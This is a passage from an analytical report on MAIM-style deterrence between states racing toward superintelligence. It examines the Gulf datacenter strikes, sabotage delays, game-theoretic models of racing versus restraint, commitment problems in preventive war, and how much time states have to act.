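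A few drones therefore did more lasting damage to these buildings than covert sabotage probably would, but they had much less effect on the work inside. Amazon advised its customers to move to other regions, and AP found that the disruption was local and limited, because the company designs its services so that losing one datacenter matters little. An AI developer with spare capacity elsewhere could similarly lose a site for a year and lose only weeks of research. A developer that had concentrated its chips in one place could not move its work in this way. AI datacenters are also larger than those Iran hit, which makes them easier targets, and they cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt to replace.

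The comparison with MAIM is limited because Iran attacked during a general war and was not trying to stop a dangerous AI project. Amazon also had little reason to rebuild quickly in a region still under attack, whereas a government that believed it was in a race for superintelligence would presumably spend whatever it took to rebuild. The recovery times in the Gulf therefore probably overstate how long a strike would delay a determined state.

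Later events are better evidence of how builders react to threats. Iran's Revolutionary Guard published a list of 18 companies as possible targets in late March, and the threats continued. *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* (Stephen N R, 2026) describes a warning that attacks on American AI infrastructure could cause a crisis worse than the Great Depression. Doug Madory, an analyst quoted by Hindustan Times, compared datacenters to ships in the Strait of Hormuz: "if you hit two, you scare the others off." Some investors held back. Boards of international developers became more cautious about new commitments, and OpenAI had still not signed a lease for a planned complex in Abu Dhabi by September.

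But construction on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf continued without broad stoppages, EnterpriseAM reports, though builders changed their plans. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the Emirates are quietly revising a five-gigawatt project, one of the largest outside the United States. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes the new design as a dispersed network of smaller, hardened sites. The plan is not final, and the first gigawatt, already under construction, will probably stay where it is. In The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026), a senior Oracle executive said the company was adding sites in both countries but was reluctant to explain where they all were.

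The companies that hesitated could build in other countries, but the Gulf governments wanted the industry at home, so they adapted. A state seeking superintelligence for its own security would have even less reason to give up than those governments did. It would also be harder to attack a second time, since it would have spread out or hidden what was left.

### What a delay is worth

Even if sabotage cannot stop a project, a delay may be enough for a state that only wants to catch up. Suppose the leading country loses three months of work in every twelve to sabotage. A rival that is six months behind and suffers no sabotage then gains three months a year and draws level in two years.

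But the leader can retaliate, and the result then depends on the difference between the two countries' losses. The table assumes that both would advance at the same speed if nobody interfered.

| Leader loses each year | Follower loses each year | The gap of six months' work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Nothing | Closes in two years |
| 3 months | 1 month | Closes in three years |
| 3 months | 3 months | Stays the same |
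| 3 months | 4 months | Grows by a month each year |

When the losses are equal, the follower is still six months' work behind. In one sense it is worse off than before, because at three-quarters speed that work takes eight months.

Equal sabotage therefore helps with only one of the two fears behind MAIM. Slowing both projects gives everyone more time if the fear is losing control of a superintelligence, but it doesn't remove the threat if the follower fears domination by the leader. To reduce that threat, the follower would have to be better at sabotage than the leader, or the leader would have to have more worth attacking.

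If the leader is also faster, normally working at *a* times the follower's speed, sabotage has to take away at least 1 − 1/*a* of its working time to keep the gap from growing.

| Leader's speed compared with the follower's | Share of its time that sabotage must cost |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 17% |
| 2 times | 50% |
| 10 times | 90% |
| 17 times | 94% |

Sabotage that delays the leader by three months a year is enough to keep its lead from growing if it works up to a third faster than its rival, but it does little against a recursion. In the earlier example, half a year of research at ten times the normal pace turned a six-month lead into a five-year one. If the leader had lost a quarter of that half-year to sabotage, it would still have ended up three years and nine months ahead. To keep up with such a project, a rival would have to stop it almost completely, and neither Stuxnet nor the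 tabletop exercises give much reason to think that covert methods could do that.

These figures represent sabotage as lost time spread evenly over the year. A well-timed attack might cause a longer delay, for instance by ruining a large training run just before it finished, and an attack on spare equipment might cause no delay.

### One climb or a permanent campaign

On the threshold picture, a state climbs the ladder once, against one project, after that project has crossed the line. There have been no earlier attacks, so even a small one is a clear departure from normal relations, provided the rival recognises it as an attack. But climbing slowly takes time the attacker may not have. If the project runs at ten times the normal pace, a month spent finding out that covert sabotage has failed gives the rival ten months of normal progress. The attacker would be tempted to skip straight to a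 strike, and a rival that expected this would get no benefit from the warnings the lower rungs are supposed to provide.

If danger rises gradually, a state has more time and a weaker case for any one attack. It would probably begin with covert sabotage and continue indefinitely, because the danger would never end. *Superintelligence Strategy* and its critics mostly discuss sabotage as a response to a particular project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) allows for a longer-lasting arrangement, in which states restrain AI development by sabotaging it or threatening to. It describes the stability of this arrangement as considerably uncertain and says each side would need to see enough of the other's work and be able to disrupt it.

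Continual sabotage stops working as a warning. A laboratory that has lost about three months a year for several years will plan for the loss by keeping more backups, starting training runs earlier and hiring more security staff. Nobody will take one more failure as a sign that a rival is losing patience. To send a warning, the attacker would have to do something visibly different, such as attacking openly for the first time.

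Still, graduated attacks may suit a gradual danger. As the leader's speed rises from 1.2 to 2 times the follower's, the share of the leader's time that sabotage must take away to hold the gap steady rises from 17% to 50%. A state could increase sabotage as its rival pulled ahead and reduce it if the rival slowed down, without having to identify a single turning point. Both sides might come to understand that the amount of sabotage depended on the rival's pace. But this would restrain the rival only if it could connect the sabotage with its own conduct, which is difficult while the attacker is trying to make sabotage look like bad luck.

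Large attacks are poorly suited to a gradual race because they can overshoot. Suppose a strike sets the leader back a year when it was only six months ahead. It is then six months behind, so by MAIM's logic it should fear its attacker's lead and sabotage the attacker in turn. Sabotage on the lower rungs is easier to adjust, but it works only while the rival's projects remain vulnerable to it.

### When security removes the lower rungs

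Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect leading AI projects to become much harder to hack, partly because a developer could use many AIs to find and fix flaws in its own software. Better surveillance could make covert sabotage impractical as well. Then a state that feared its rival would have little left on the escalation ladder except the threat of missiles, which they consider dangerously unstable. They describe how even one such state could mistakenly believe that a rival was training its most advanced system in a particular datacenter, perhaps because the rival had begun to hide its work, and fire on it.

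They do not claim this will happen. It depends on whether AI helps attackers of computer networks more than defenders, which nobody knows yet. Large AI projects might also become secure against some states but not others.

The loss of the lower rungs would matter most if danger rises gradually. A state may be willing to launch a missile strike to stop an intelligence recursion, but it is much less likely to launch one over a slightly better model or a slightly more automated laboratory. If missiles are the state's only option, a well-protected rival can keep taking such small steps without being stopped.

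### The case for leaving projects exposed

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep AI projects vulnerable to sabotage. They consider it implausible that anyone could secure a project against a superpower, and they think trying would be escalatory. Rivals could sabotage a buried datacenter throughout its long construction, and they would have reason to do so before its defences were complete.

The proposal is modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which at first allowed each superpower two defensive sites with up to 100 interceptor missiles each, far too few to stop a full nuclear attack. Neither side could hope to start a war and then block the other's retaliation, so neither needed to keep building missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Similarly, if no state can protect a bid for superintelligence from sabotage, none can expect its bid to succeed.

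Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. The superpowers left their territory exposed to retaliation but protected the forces that would retaliate, and peace depended on neither side being able to gain by attacking first. MAIM leaves AI projects exposed to a first attack. He recommends that the United States disperse, conceal, harden and defend its AI infrastructure, and build in spare capacity. He also doubts that either country could do enough damage, because without nuclear weapons neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland.

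The choice between exposure and protection depends largely on how suddenly danger arrives. If a lead could become decisive within months, a rival's well-protected project would be frightening, and keeping it vulnerable might be worth the risk of an attack. If leads grow slowly enough for other countries to catch up, vulnerability does less good and mainly gives a nervous government a target. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps", which is consistent with his advice. The argument of Hendrycks and colleagues holds only if a sudden decisive lead is at least a serious possibility.

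The Gulf attacks add a practical difficulty, which is that a datacenter China could disable is also exposed to weaker states and terrorists. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told EnterpriseAM that datacenters are "soft targets" whose locations appear on Google Maps. Nets and jammers that disrupt drones' navigation are fairly cheap, while missile defences and underground construction cost far more. States might agree to allow the cheap measures and prohibit the expensive ones, but such a bargain might not last. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, arguing that it needed protection against missiles from terrorists and hostile smaller states.

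An agreement to leave software exposed would be even harder to keep. Hendrycks and colleagues want laboratories to protect dangerous models from terrorists, but a laboratory that fixes the flaws criminals exploit also fixes some that a foreign intelligence service would need. Inspectors could notice a bunker under construction, but a treaty could hardly forbid a company from repairing its own code. Ordinary maintenance may therefore remove the lower rungs of the ladder, even if no government decides to fortify its AI projects.

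## Whether the threat would be believed and would be enough

Sabotage that works can still fail as a deterrent if the rival doubts it will come or wants superintelligence badly enough to take the risk. The last three conditions on MIRI's list cover these possibilities: whether the deterrer is willing to act, how large the threatened harm is compared with what the rival hopes to gain, and whether the rival responds to either.

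### The rival's choice

Let *q* be the chance that other states stop a project, *G* the gain if it succeeds, *L* the loss if they stop it, and *H* the value of holding back. The rival races if

(1 − *q*)*G* − *qL* > *H*.

*L* falls only on a project that fails, unlike the penalty in the inequality near the start of the report. Suppose success is worth 100, failure brings a loss of 20 and holding back is worth nothing. The threat deters only if *q* is above 0.83, so even an 80% chance of failure would not be enough. In general, *q* has to exceed (*G* − *H*)/(*G* + *L*). The table keeps the gain at 100 and varies the rest.

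| What the rival expects | *L* | *H* | *q* needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 20 | 0 | 83% |
| Sabotage costs it no more than holding back would | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| It can keep ordinary AI if it holds back | 20 | 30 | 58% |
| Attackers will also hit targets unrelated to AI | 200 | 0 | 33% |
| Another state will win if it holds back | 20 | −50 | No chance is high enough |

The second row is an objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's RAND commentary. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and is attacked. It might as well defy the threat, since any chance of success is better than none.

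This objection is right if holding back means giving up advanced AI altogether. But a state that avoided only a recursion could keep selling and using ordinary AI, as in the third row, and a strike on its datacenters would destroy the chips that also run those services. The objection therefore becomes stronger as the red line moves earlier. MIRI wants an earlier line so that states have more time to react, but an earlier line leaves the rival with less to lose by crossing it.

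The last row is worse for MAIM, because no threat of sabotage can deter a state that thinks holding back is worse than failing. MIRI expects a state to be extremely motivated if it believes a rival might reach superintelligence first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formal reason why fear of disaster may not restrain such a state. In a nuclear standoff, the prospect of retaliation discourages attack. Leaving aside losses from the attack itself, a state with an even chance of disarming its enemy needs a prize at least as large as the devastation it risks to justify attacking. In the paper's model of a race to AGI, the leader dominates everyone else if it succeeds and brings ruin on everyone if it loses control, so a state that waits is still exposed to both domination and ruin.

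Sabotage could supply some of the missing restraint, because it harms the state that races. But that state must also believe that someone will stop its rivals, or it returns to the situation in the last row. The United States cannot deter China from racing just by being good at sabotage if China expects the United States to race without being stopped.

### Steering a rival that will not stop

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the equal-cost objection by arguing that MAIM can be useful even against a rival determined to pursue superintelligence whatever the consequences. States would threaten to sabotage projects that use especially risky methods, such as a recursion, which would encourage the rival to use safer ones. The rival would also have to protect its project with money it could otherwise spend on research.

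Steering a rival toward a slower, supervised programme takes a much weaker threat than making it give up superintelligence. Suppose the rival can choose between a recursion worth 100 and a slower programme worth 80 that nobody would attack. If sabotage of the recursion would leave it with a loss of 20, it prefers the slower programme once the chance of sabotage succeeding exceeds about 17%.

A supervised programme is less likely to escape control, which is good for everyone. But a threat aimed only at full automation would push developers towards something like the sign-off laboratory, which is still very fast despite its human reviewers. A state that feared domination by a rival would hardly be safer.

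Hendrycks and Khoja add that if a rival fortifies its project and refuses to talk, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. That is doubtful, since a state might protect its datacenters simply because others have threatened to attack them. Mazarr recommends that the United States adopt this protection as a way of keeping the peace. If Washington took his advice and Beijing read it as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, the protection could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

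They do not think a state would race at all costs if it expected such a robust response, but whether it would expect one is still an open question.

### Deterring the saboteur

The chance *q* depends on how likely an attack is and how likely it is to work. If sabotage works nine times in ten, a rival that gives up only when *q* is above 83% must be about 93% sure that someone will attempt it. Governments are rarely that convincing. Delaney remarks that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so the United States might mistake a real threat for a bluff.

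A state threatened with sabotage might also have good reason to doubt the threat. Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem for MAIM's credibility is that threats can deter sabotage too. They point out that the United States declared in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney also sketch an alternative strategy that relies on this, in which the United States commits to massive retaliation, hardens its AI projects and hides their progress.

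The deterring state's choice can be put in the same terms as its rival's. Sabotage is worthwhile if

(chance that it works) × (harm it prevents) > (chance of war) × (cost of war).

If a war would be ten times as bad for a state as a rival's superintelligence, even sabotage that is certain to work is worthwhile only while the chance of war stays below 10%. If the sabotage has a 50% chance of working, the limit is 5%. A rival that can push the risk of war above that limit can deter sabotage without protecting its datacenters.

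The vague American threat against cyberattacks, which Hendrycks and Khoja cite as a successful red line, is therefore an awkward example for them, because if it works as well as they think, it may also discourage cyberattacks on American AI. It is unclear, though, whether a private company's training run would count as critical infrastructure.

But the counter-threat is also hard to believe, especially as a response to covert sabotage. Few people would believe that the United States would start a nuclear war over a corrupted training run, and it couldn't easily retaliate if it didn't know who was responsible. The counter-threat is most convincing against strikes, such as a missile attack on American soil.

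Unfortunately for MAIM, the attacks that a rival would most readily expect are probably the ones that would delay it least. Delaney lists possible Chinese attacks in order of severity, from cyberattacks on training runs, through assassinations of researchers and conventional missiles, to a nuclear explosion high above the United States that would wreck electronics across the country. He thinks the nuclear explosion might set American AI back by years, but that China is far less likely to attempt it than cyberattacks.

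States have long tried to make extreme threats believable by taking the decision out of leaders' hands. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Such a system needs an unmistakable signal, such as nuclear explosions on home soil. Without one, somebody would have to decide that it was time to carry out the threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists whether world leaders would do so among its open research questions.

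The threat of sabotage may also work only for a limited time. Mazarr argues that a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it could prevent the attack, and so would have a veto over the other side's strategy. A rival that thinks it can get there quickly therefore has less reason to fear sabotage.

### Attacking something that everyone regards as normal

Governments and companies train AI models openly, and most people consider this legitimate, but they don't consider it legitimate to fire missiles at datacenters. Wildeford and Delaney argue that for MAIM to hold, states would have to start treating large training runs or datacenters as acts of war. Until then, an attacker would look like the aggressor and could expect to lose the sympathy of countries that might otherwise share its fears.

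Rehman and his colleagues make a related complaint, that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state bidding for dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively. They see such a bid as a possible act of war and sabotage as self-defence. They expect norms to change once governments understand what is at stake, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

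The moral argument has some force. If a project would let one state dominate all the others, it is hard to see why they should have to wait for it to finish. But the argument assumes a known bid for dominance, whereas other states would see a company training a better model. They would have to persuade the rest of the world that this company, unlike competitors doing similar work, was helping its government towards a monopoly.

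MAD shows that strategic ideas can change completely within a generation, but governments came to accept it after the world had seen what atomic bombs did to two cities. AI might produce a comparable shock, perhaps a cyberweapon that disables an army, though a shock of that size could come too late for prevention.

Delaney points out that the norms are uneven, since states already treat cyberattacks as fairly normal. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly note that intelligence agencies and cyber forces routinely spy on rivals and prepare attacks. Norms therefore do little to prevent the mildest forms of sabotage. They could also weaken suddenly for the more violent forms. Delaney notes that attacks on American datacenters would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. Iran's strikes on Amazon's datacenters fit this pattern, since they came after a war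 had started.

### Whether mutual restraint can last

A different objection comes from game theory. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no side can gain by changing only its own choice. Peace is an equilibrium under MAD because neither side gains by launching first. According to this objection, the payoff from superintelligence under MAIM is so large, perhaps even infinite, that racing is always better than restraint, while sabotage only delays the racer. States would then race and attack one another, and the regime would never become stable.

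This argument depends mostly on the assumption that the prize, *G*, is infinite, but governments do not treat any prize that way. If *G* were infinite, any chance of success would justify any finite loss, so no threat of this kind could deter anyone. Nuclear deterrence would likewise fail against anyone who put an infinite value on conquest. Plans would also be impossible to rank, because a careful project and a reckless one would both have infinite expected value as long as each had some chance of success.

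With finite numbers, the answer depends on *q*. Suppose two states each choose whether to race. If neither races, each gets 30 from ordinary AI and normal relations. If either races, neither state gets this 30. The winner of a race gains 100 and the other state loses 100. If both race unhindered, they are equally likely to win. A state whose project is sabotaged loses 20. The table shows the expected result for one state if each project has a separate 70% chance of being stopped by sabotage.

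| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 30 | −30 |
| This state races | 16 | −14 |

Each state does better by doing what the other does, whether that is holding back or racing. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. If the chance of sabotage were below 58%, only racing would be stable, and above 83% only restraint would be. So the objection holds for weak sabotage but not in general.

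*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause, reviews earlier work that reaches a similar view. Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which mutual restraint suits both sides if each can rely on the other. They argue that racing raises the risk of great-power war and of losing control of AI, so they reject the more familiar comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The table above includes neither risk, and adding them would make racing less attractive.

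The objection is right that states may attack when they shouldn't, and this is a real weakness. In the example, mistaken sabotage makes a state that holds back lose 20 as well as the benefits of peace. If the chance of this is more than 28%, racing becomes the better choice even if the other side holds back. Deterrence depends on the difference between how others treat a state when it races and when it doesn't. Frequent sabotage by a nervous rival narrows that difference and can deter less than rare but accurate sabotage.

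### Leaders who weigh risks differently

These calculations assume that each state acts as a single decision-maker and carefully weighs its expected gains and losses. MIRI's seventh condition requires only that the rival considers consequences when it decides. Many leaders are averse to risk, and they may dread having to explain why they spent hundreds of billions on a project that a rival wrecked. This could help MAIM. If a government in the first example weighed losses four times as heavily as gains, a 56% chance of losing its project would deter it, instead of 83%.

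But the same aversion to losses works against MAIM if leaders see restraint itself as a loss. A government that expects to fall permanently behind may take risks to avoid it, and the more heavily it weighs losses, the more risk it will accept. MIRI doubts that either the United States or China is content with the present balance. China wants to match or exceed the United States in science and technology, and the United States has reasons to use AI against a rising China.

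Private companies also complicate deterrence. MIRI suggests that a government may let its companies continue because it fears that intervening would spoil its chance of winning. A company would lose its datacenter in an attack but would bear only a small part of the harm from a war. Delaney expects the American government to take more control of these decisions if China starts attacking, so the threat might not reach anyone able to respond to it until after the first attack.

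Pride matters too. Wildeford and Delaney warn that American politicians could present a negotiated slowdown as giving in to blackmail, even if it was in the country's interest. In his later review, Delaney suggests that the United States could avoid this by saying it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns. China might agree to slow its work in return. A private warning from a rival willing to accept the same limits would probably be easier to obey than a public ultimatum.

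### Delaney's estimate

Delaney has tried to put numbers on the whole argument. Taking the United States as the leader, he divides it into three premises and gives his credence in each:

1. China will expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%). By this he means that the Communist Party loses power or China stops being a great power.
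2. If so, China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage (about 60%).
3. If both of these hold, the United States will back down to avoid a world war (about 60%).

Multiplied together, these give about 25%. The multiplication doesn't require the premises to be "largely independent", as he calls them, because each later credence already assumes that the earlier premises hold. But the credences should allow for the way the premises affect one another. For example, China is more likely to attack if it expects the Americans to yield, so an attack is some evidence that they will.

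The same credences imply chances for the other outcomes as well.

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 30% |
| China expects it but doesn't cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months. By his own definitions, that delay happens in both of the last two rows, so its chance is about 42%. The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also gives way. The other 17% is the chance that the delay happens but the United States does not give way, which includes some of the worst possibilities, such as a continued race under attack and a war between nuclear powers.

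The estimate also leaves out the outcome MAIM's supporters most want, in which the threat alone persuades the United States not to race. China would then have no reason to attack, and the second premise would be false. Delaney recognises that the United States might hold back in advance, but his figure doesn't count this possibility. The figure is closer to a forecast of successful coercion after an attack than to the probability that deterrence works.

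The figure also doesn't cover whether the outcome would be good or would last, which Delaney treats as separate questions. It is sensitive to small changes in the credences. Adding ten points to each raises it to 39%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 15%.

The first premise has the least support in present behaviour. Mazarr reports that, in most accounts, Chinese officials see a gradual competition and no approaching moment of strategic defeat. Delaney plausibly expects China's awareness to grow as AI improves, but he also notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.

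### Smaller steps and smaller threats

If danger rises gradually, both sides have less at stake in any one decision. Suppose the rival would gain 10 units from the next step and would still lose 20 if its project were sabotaged. A 33% chance of sabotage is then enough to deter it, compared with 83% for the whole prize. But the step would also harm the other state by only 10 units. If war would harm that state by 1,000, it can accept at most a 1% risk of war to prevent the step, compared with 10% to prevent a monopoly.

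The other state could choose a milder attack to limit the risk of war. But if that reduced the rival's loss from 20 to 2, the rival would again need to face an 83% chance of sabotage to be deterred, because its gain and loss would have shrunk in proportion. Gradual progress makes deterrence easier only if the penalty stays large while the step is small, and a rival is likely to doubt that a small step would bring a large penalty.

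Much then depends on how far ahead each side looks. A rival may want only the next product, or it may value each step as progress towards a monopoly. The other state may consider only that step or everything that could follow. The table shows the chance of sabotage needed to deter the rival and the greatest risk of war the other state would accept, assuming the loss from sabotage stays at 20.

| | The other state weighs only this step | The other state weighs the whole advance |
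|---|---|---|
| The rival wants only this step | 33% needed; 1% risk accepted | 33% needed; 10% risk accepted |
| The rival wants the whole prize | 83% needed; 1% risk accepted | 83% needed; 10% risk accepted |

MAIM works best against a company that wants to sell its next model, when the foreign government watching it is thinking about where the models will lead. It works worst against a government that has a long-term plan for dominance while its rivals judge each new model by itself. Mazarr expects gradual progress to reduce the temptation to attack, since no single moment would let anyone impose absolute hegemony. If he is right, states would have little use for the threat. But if he is wrong because one state is patiently working towards a monopoly, its rivals' weaker temptation to attack would make their threats hardest to believe.

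## Preventive action and the time left for it

A state that fears a rival's growing strength could bargain with it before attacking. War would do both states great harm, so some settlement ought to leave both better off than fighting, such as a share of the gains from AI and a guarantee of the weaker state's independence. A preventive attack makes sense only if they cannot find such a settlement or cannot rely on it.

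### Promises that the stronger state could break

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why states fight when both would prefer a bargain. They may hide their strength or resolve in the hope of better terms, and so misjudge each other. Or they may understand each other but be unable to trust each other to keep the bargain, because no higher authority can enforce it. Political scientists call the second reason a commitment problem.

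Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes how commitment problems lead to preventive war. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept. But both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state dominates, so the declining state may attack while it still can. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that both of Fearon's causes of war apply to advanced AI, especially the commitment problem.

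Suppose the United States is close to superintelligence and promises to respect China's sovereignty. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do now that would bind it once it had superintelligence and international pressure no longer worked on it. One option he considers is for the AI's governing rules to forbid it from helping to overthrow foreign governments and require it to block attempts to build a new AI without this safeguard. He thinks the United States may be reluctant to accept such a tight constraint. China would also need some way to confirm that the AI had these rules and would follow them.

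The promise might still be worth something if breaking it would bring heavy losses. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would let the United States almost certainly get its way, from an overwhelming one, which would let it do so while losing almost nothing. With only a decisive advantage, it might prefer trade to a confrontation that put even a few American cities at risk. Rendall and colleagues add that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments. Such tools would help most if they arrived before any state was far ahead, which is more likely if AI advances slowly.

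Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that states can have something to bargain over even when only one of them can win the prize, as may seem to be the case with superintelligence. Suppose a war would give one state a 60% chance of the prize and the other 40%, but would destroy a fifth of the prize's value. The two states could expect 48% and 32% of the original value from fighting. If they drew lots with the same odds, they could expect 60% and 40%, so both would do better. The obstacle is getting the loser to accept the result.

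### When a rising state can no longer buy peace

Powell also works out when a commitment problem makes war unavoidable. In his model, two states divide a stream of benefits worth 1 in each period. Delaying a benefit by one period multiplies its present value by δ, which is between 0 and 1, so the whole stream is worth *B* = 1/(1 − δ). The rising state can secure *M*₁(*t*) by fighting at time *t*, and the declining state can secure *M*₂(*t*). Fighting destroys some of the benefits.

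To keep the peace, the rising state must offer the declining state at least *M*₂(*t*). It can hand over everything in the current period. From the next period on, it can credibly promise only what is left after keeping *M*₁(*t* + 1) for itself, since it would fight rather than accept less. Its best credible offer is therefore

1 + δ[*B* − *M*₁(*t* + 1)].

If *M*₂(*t*) is greater than this, the declining state attacks. Rearranging the terms gives Powell's condition:

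δ*M*₁(*t* + 1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)].

The left side is the shift in power over one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each state gets as much as it could by fighting. War follows when the shift is larger than the surplus.

For example, suppose the benefits are worth 100 in total, and ignore discounting for now. The rising state could secure 20 by fighting today and the declining state 60, which leaves a surplus of 20. If the rising state will soon be able to secure 80, it cannot credibly promise to leave the declining state more than 20 from then on. The declining state can get 60 by fighting now, so it attacks. If the rising state will soon be able to secure only 30, it can still leave the declining state 70, which is enough to prevent an attack. A total shift of 60 can therefore happen without war if it comes in six steps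 of 10, because concessions can prevent an attack at each step.

A slow change therefore gives the declining state less reason to attack, because its rival can still compensate it for each step. It also leaves the declining state with no obvious moment to attack.

### Why small steps can still add up to a rapid shift

Six small shifts are safe only if enough time passes between them. Powell's condition compares one period with the next, but the declining state can apply the same reasoning to the whole rise. Even if it received all the benefits until the rise was complete, waiting would be better than fighting only if the rising state's eventual 80 was worth no more than 40 today. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the rise would have to take more than 13 years. If the rise took five years, the declining state could expect at most 38 from waiting, compared with 60 from fighting.

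"Gradual" can therefore mean smooth or slow, and only slowness removes the motive for preventive action. A government that mainly cares about the next few years is easier to satisfy with concessions. At a discount rate of 20%, the same rise would need to take just over three years to remove the motive. But AI that compressed a decade of progress into a year could make a shift in power rapid by almost any standard, even if nobody could point to a sudden step. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare", so ordinary growth is a poor guide to how states would react to one.

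The rising state must also actually compensate the other state. With AI, it might provide access to its best models, share revenue or make concessions in an unrelated dispute. The rival in the earlier ten-step example offered nothing, so a government that looked ahead had good reason to respond at once.

Powell reports a related result of Fearon's about bargaining over things that themselves bring power, such as strategic territory. Advanced chips may be a modern equivalent. In Fearon's model, the states never fight as long as small concessions bring only small changes in power, even though each concession makes the next harder to refuse. Each round, the stronger state asks for just enough to leave the weaker one indifferent between giving way and fighting, so the weaker state keeps the peace but gives up a little more.

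War can break out in this model if a single concession causes a jump in one state's power, as surrendering a mountain pass might. In Fearon's version, a jump of any size can lead to war if the states are patient. Powell traces this to an assumption that makes the losses from war negligible over a long enough future. If fighting instead destroys a fixed fraction *d* of all the benefits, the stronger state's chance of winning has to jump by at least *d*/(1 − *d*) for war to break out. The same threshold applies to preventive war between patient states when one is about to become stronger for any other reason.

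| Share of the benefits that fighting destroys | Rise in the rival's chance of winning needed for war |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2 percentage points |
| 10% | 11 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 40% | 67 points |
| 50% | 100 points |

If war would destroy more than half of what the two states have to divide, no shift in power is large enough to justify it. A nuclear war would probably destroy that much. Covert sabotage destroys much less, so a state might use it against a far smaller shift. But the model assumes that fighting settles the dispute by letting each side lock in its expected share. Sabotage only delays a project, and the commitment problem returns once the rival has rebuilt. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) similarly object that the theory as a whole doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem unless one side destroys the other.

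### The advantage of striking first

A state may also attack because it fears its rival will attack first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who is shot may not live to retaliate.

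Suppose a state wins 70% of wars when it attacks first and 30% when it is attacked. Fearon's analysis implies that no peace is stable if the two sides' combined costs of war are less than 40% of the value of the prize. Powell shows that this is another commitment problem caused by a shift in power, because a state that decides not to attack gives its rival the chance to strike first.

This makes Mazarr's objection to exposed AI projects more precise. MAIM is dangerous if a state can protect its own project by attacking first. Destroying a datacenter with a missile does not disarm the victim's hackers and missile crews, so the victim can usually reply in kind. Attacking first would bring a much larger advantage if the datacenter ran the AIs the victim relied on for cyberattacks or defence.

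### The window for action

Whatever its motive, a state can only use force while the project can still be stopped. Measured from the start of the dangerous work, the preventive window is

time until the project can no longer be stopped − time to notice it − time to decide and act.

Suppose a government needs four months to notice the project and three more to decide and act. If the chance to stop the project lasts only two months, the government is five months too late. If it lasts twelve months, the government has five months to spare. If it lasts five years, the government has more than four years to spare, but no date stands out as the time to act, and it can always find a reason to wait.

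The largest uncertainty is how long a recursion would take. The MIRI critique warns that a recursion could outrun any response, which Hendrycks and Khoja take to mean that it would last days or weeks. Their own range is months to years, which means a response could come in time or too late. If the government needs seven months to respond, it would be four months too late for a recursion that takes three months, but would have 29 months to spare for one that takes three years.

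They also measure the time until the recursion produces superintelligence, but the project might become impossible to stop before then, for example, if the developer stored copies of its models in secret places or used its AIs to defend its networks. It might also still be possible to stop the project after that point, if the first superintelligence still depended on a few large datacenters.

Delaney thinks China's chance to respond depends on how fast AI takes off. If takeoff is too fast, China may be taken by surprise, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive lead. He thinks a takeoff over months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond, but that a large algorithmic breakthrough could still surprise it.

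A calculation shows how narrow this middle range could be. Suppose the leader starts six months ahead, a decisive lead is three years of normal progress, and the follower continues at the normal pace. If the leader works at *a* times that pace, it gains *a* − 1 months of lead every month and needs 30/(*a* − 1) months to gain a decisive lead.

| Leader's pace | Months until the lead is decisive | Months left after seven months to notice and act |
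|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times normal | 150 | 143 |
| 2 times | 30 | 23 |
| 4 times | 10 | 3 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 3.7 too late |
| 17 times | 1.9 | 5.1 too late |

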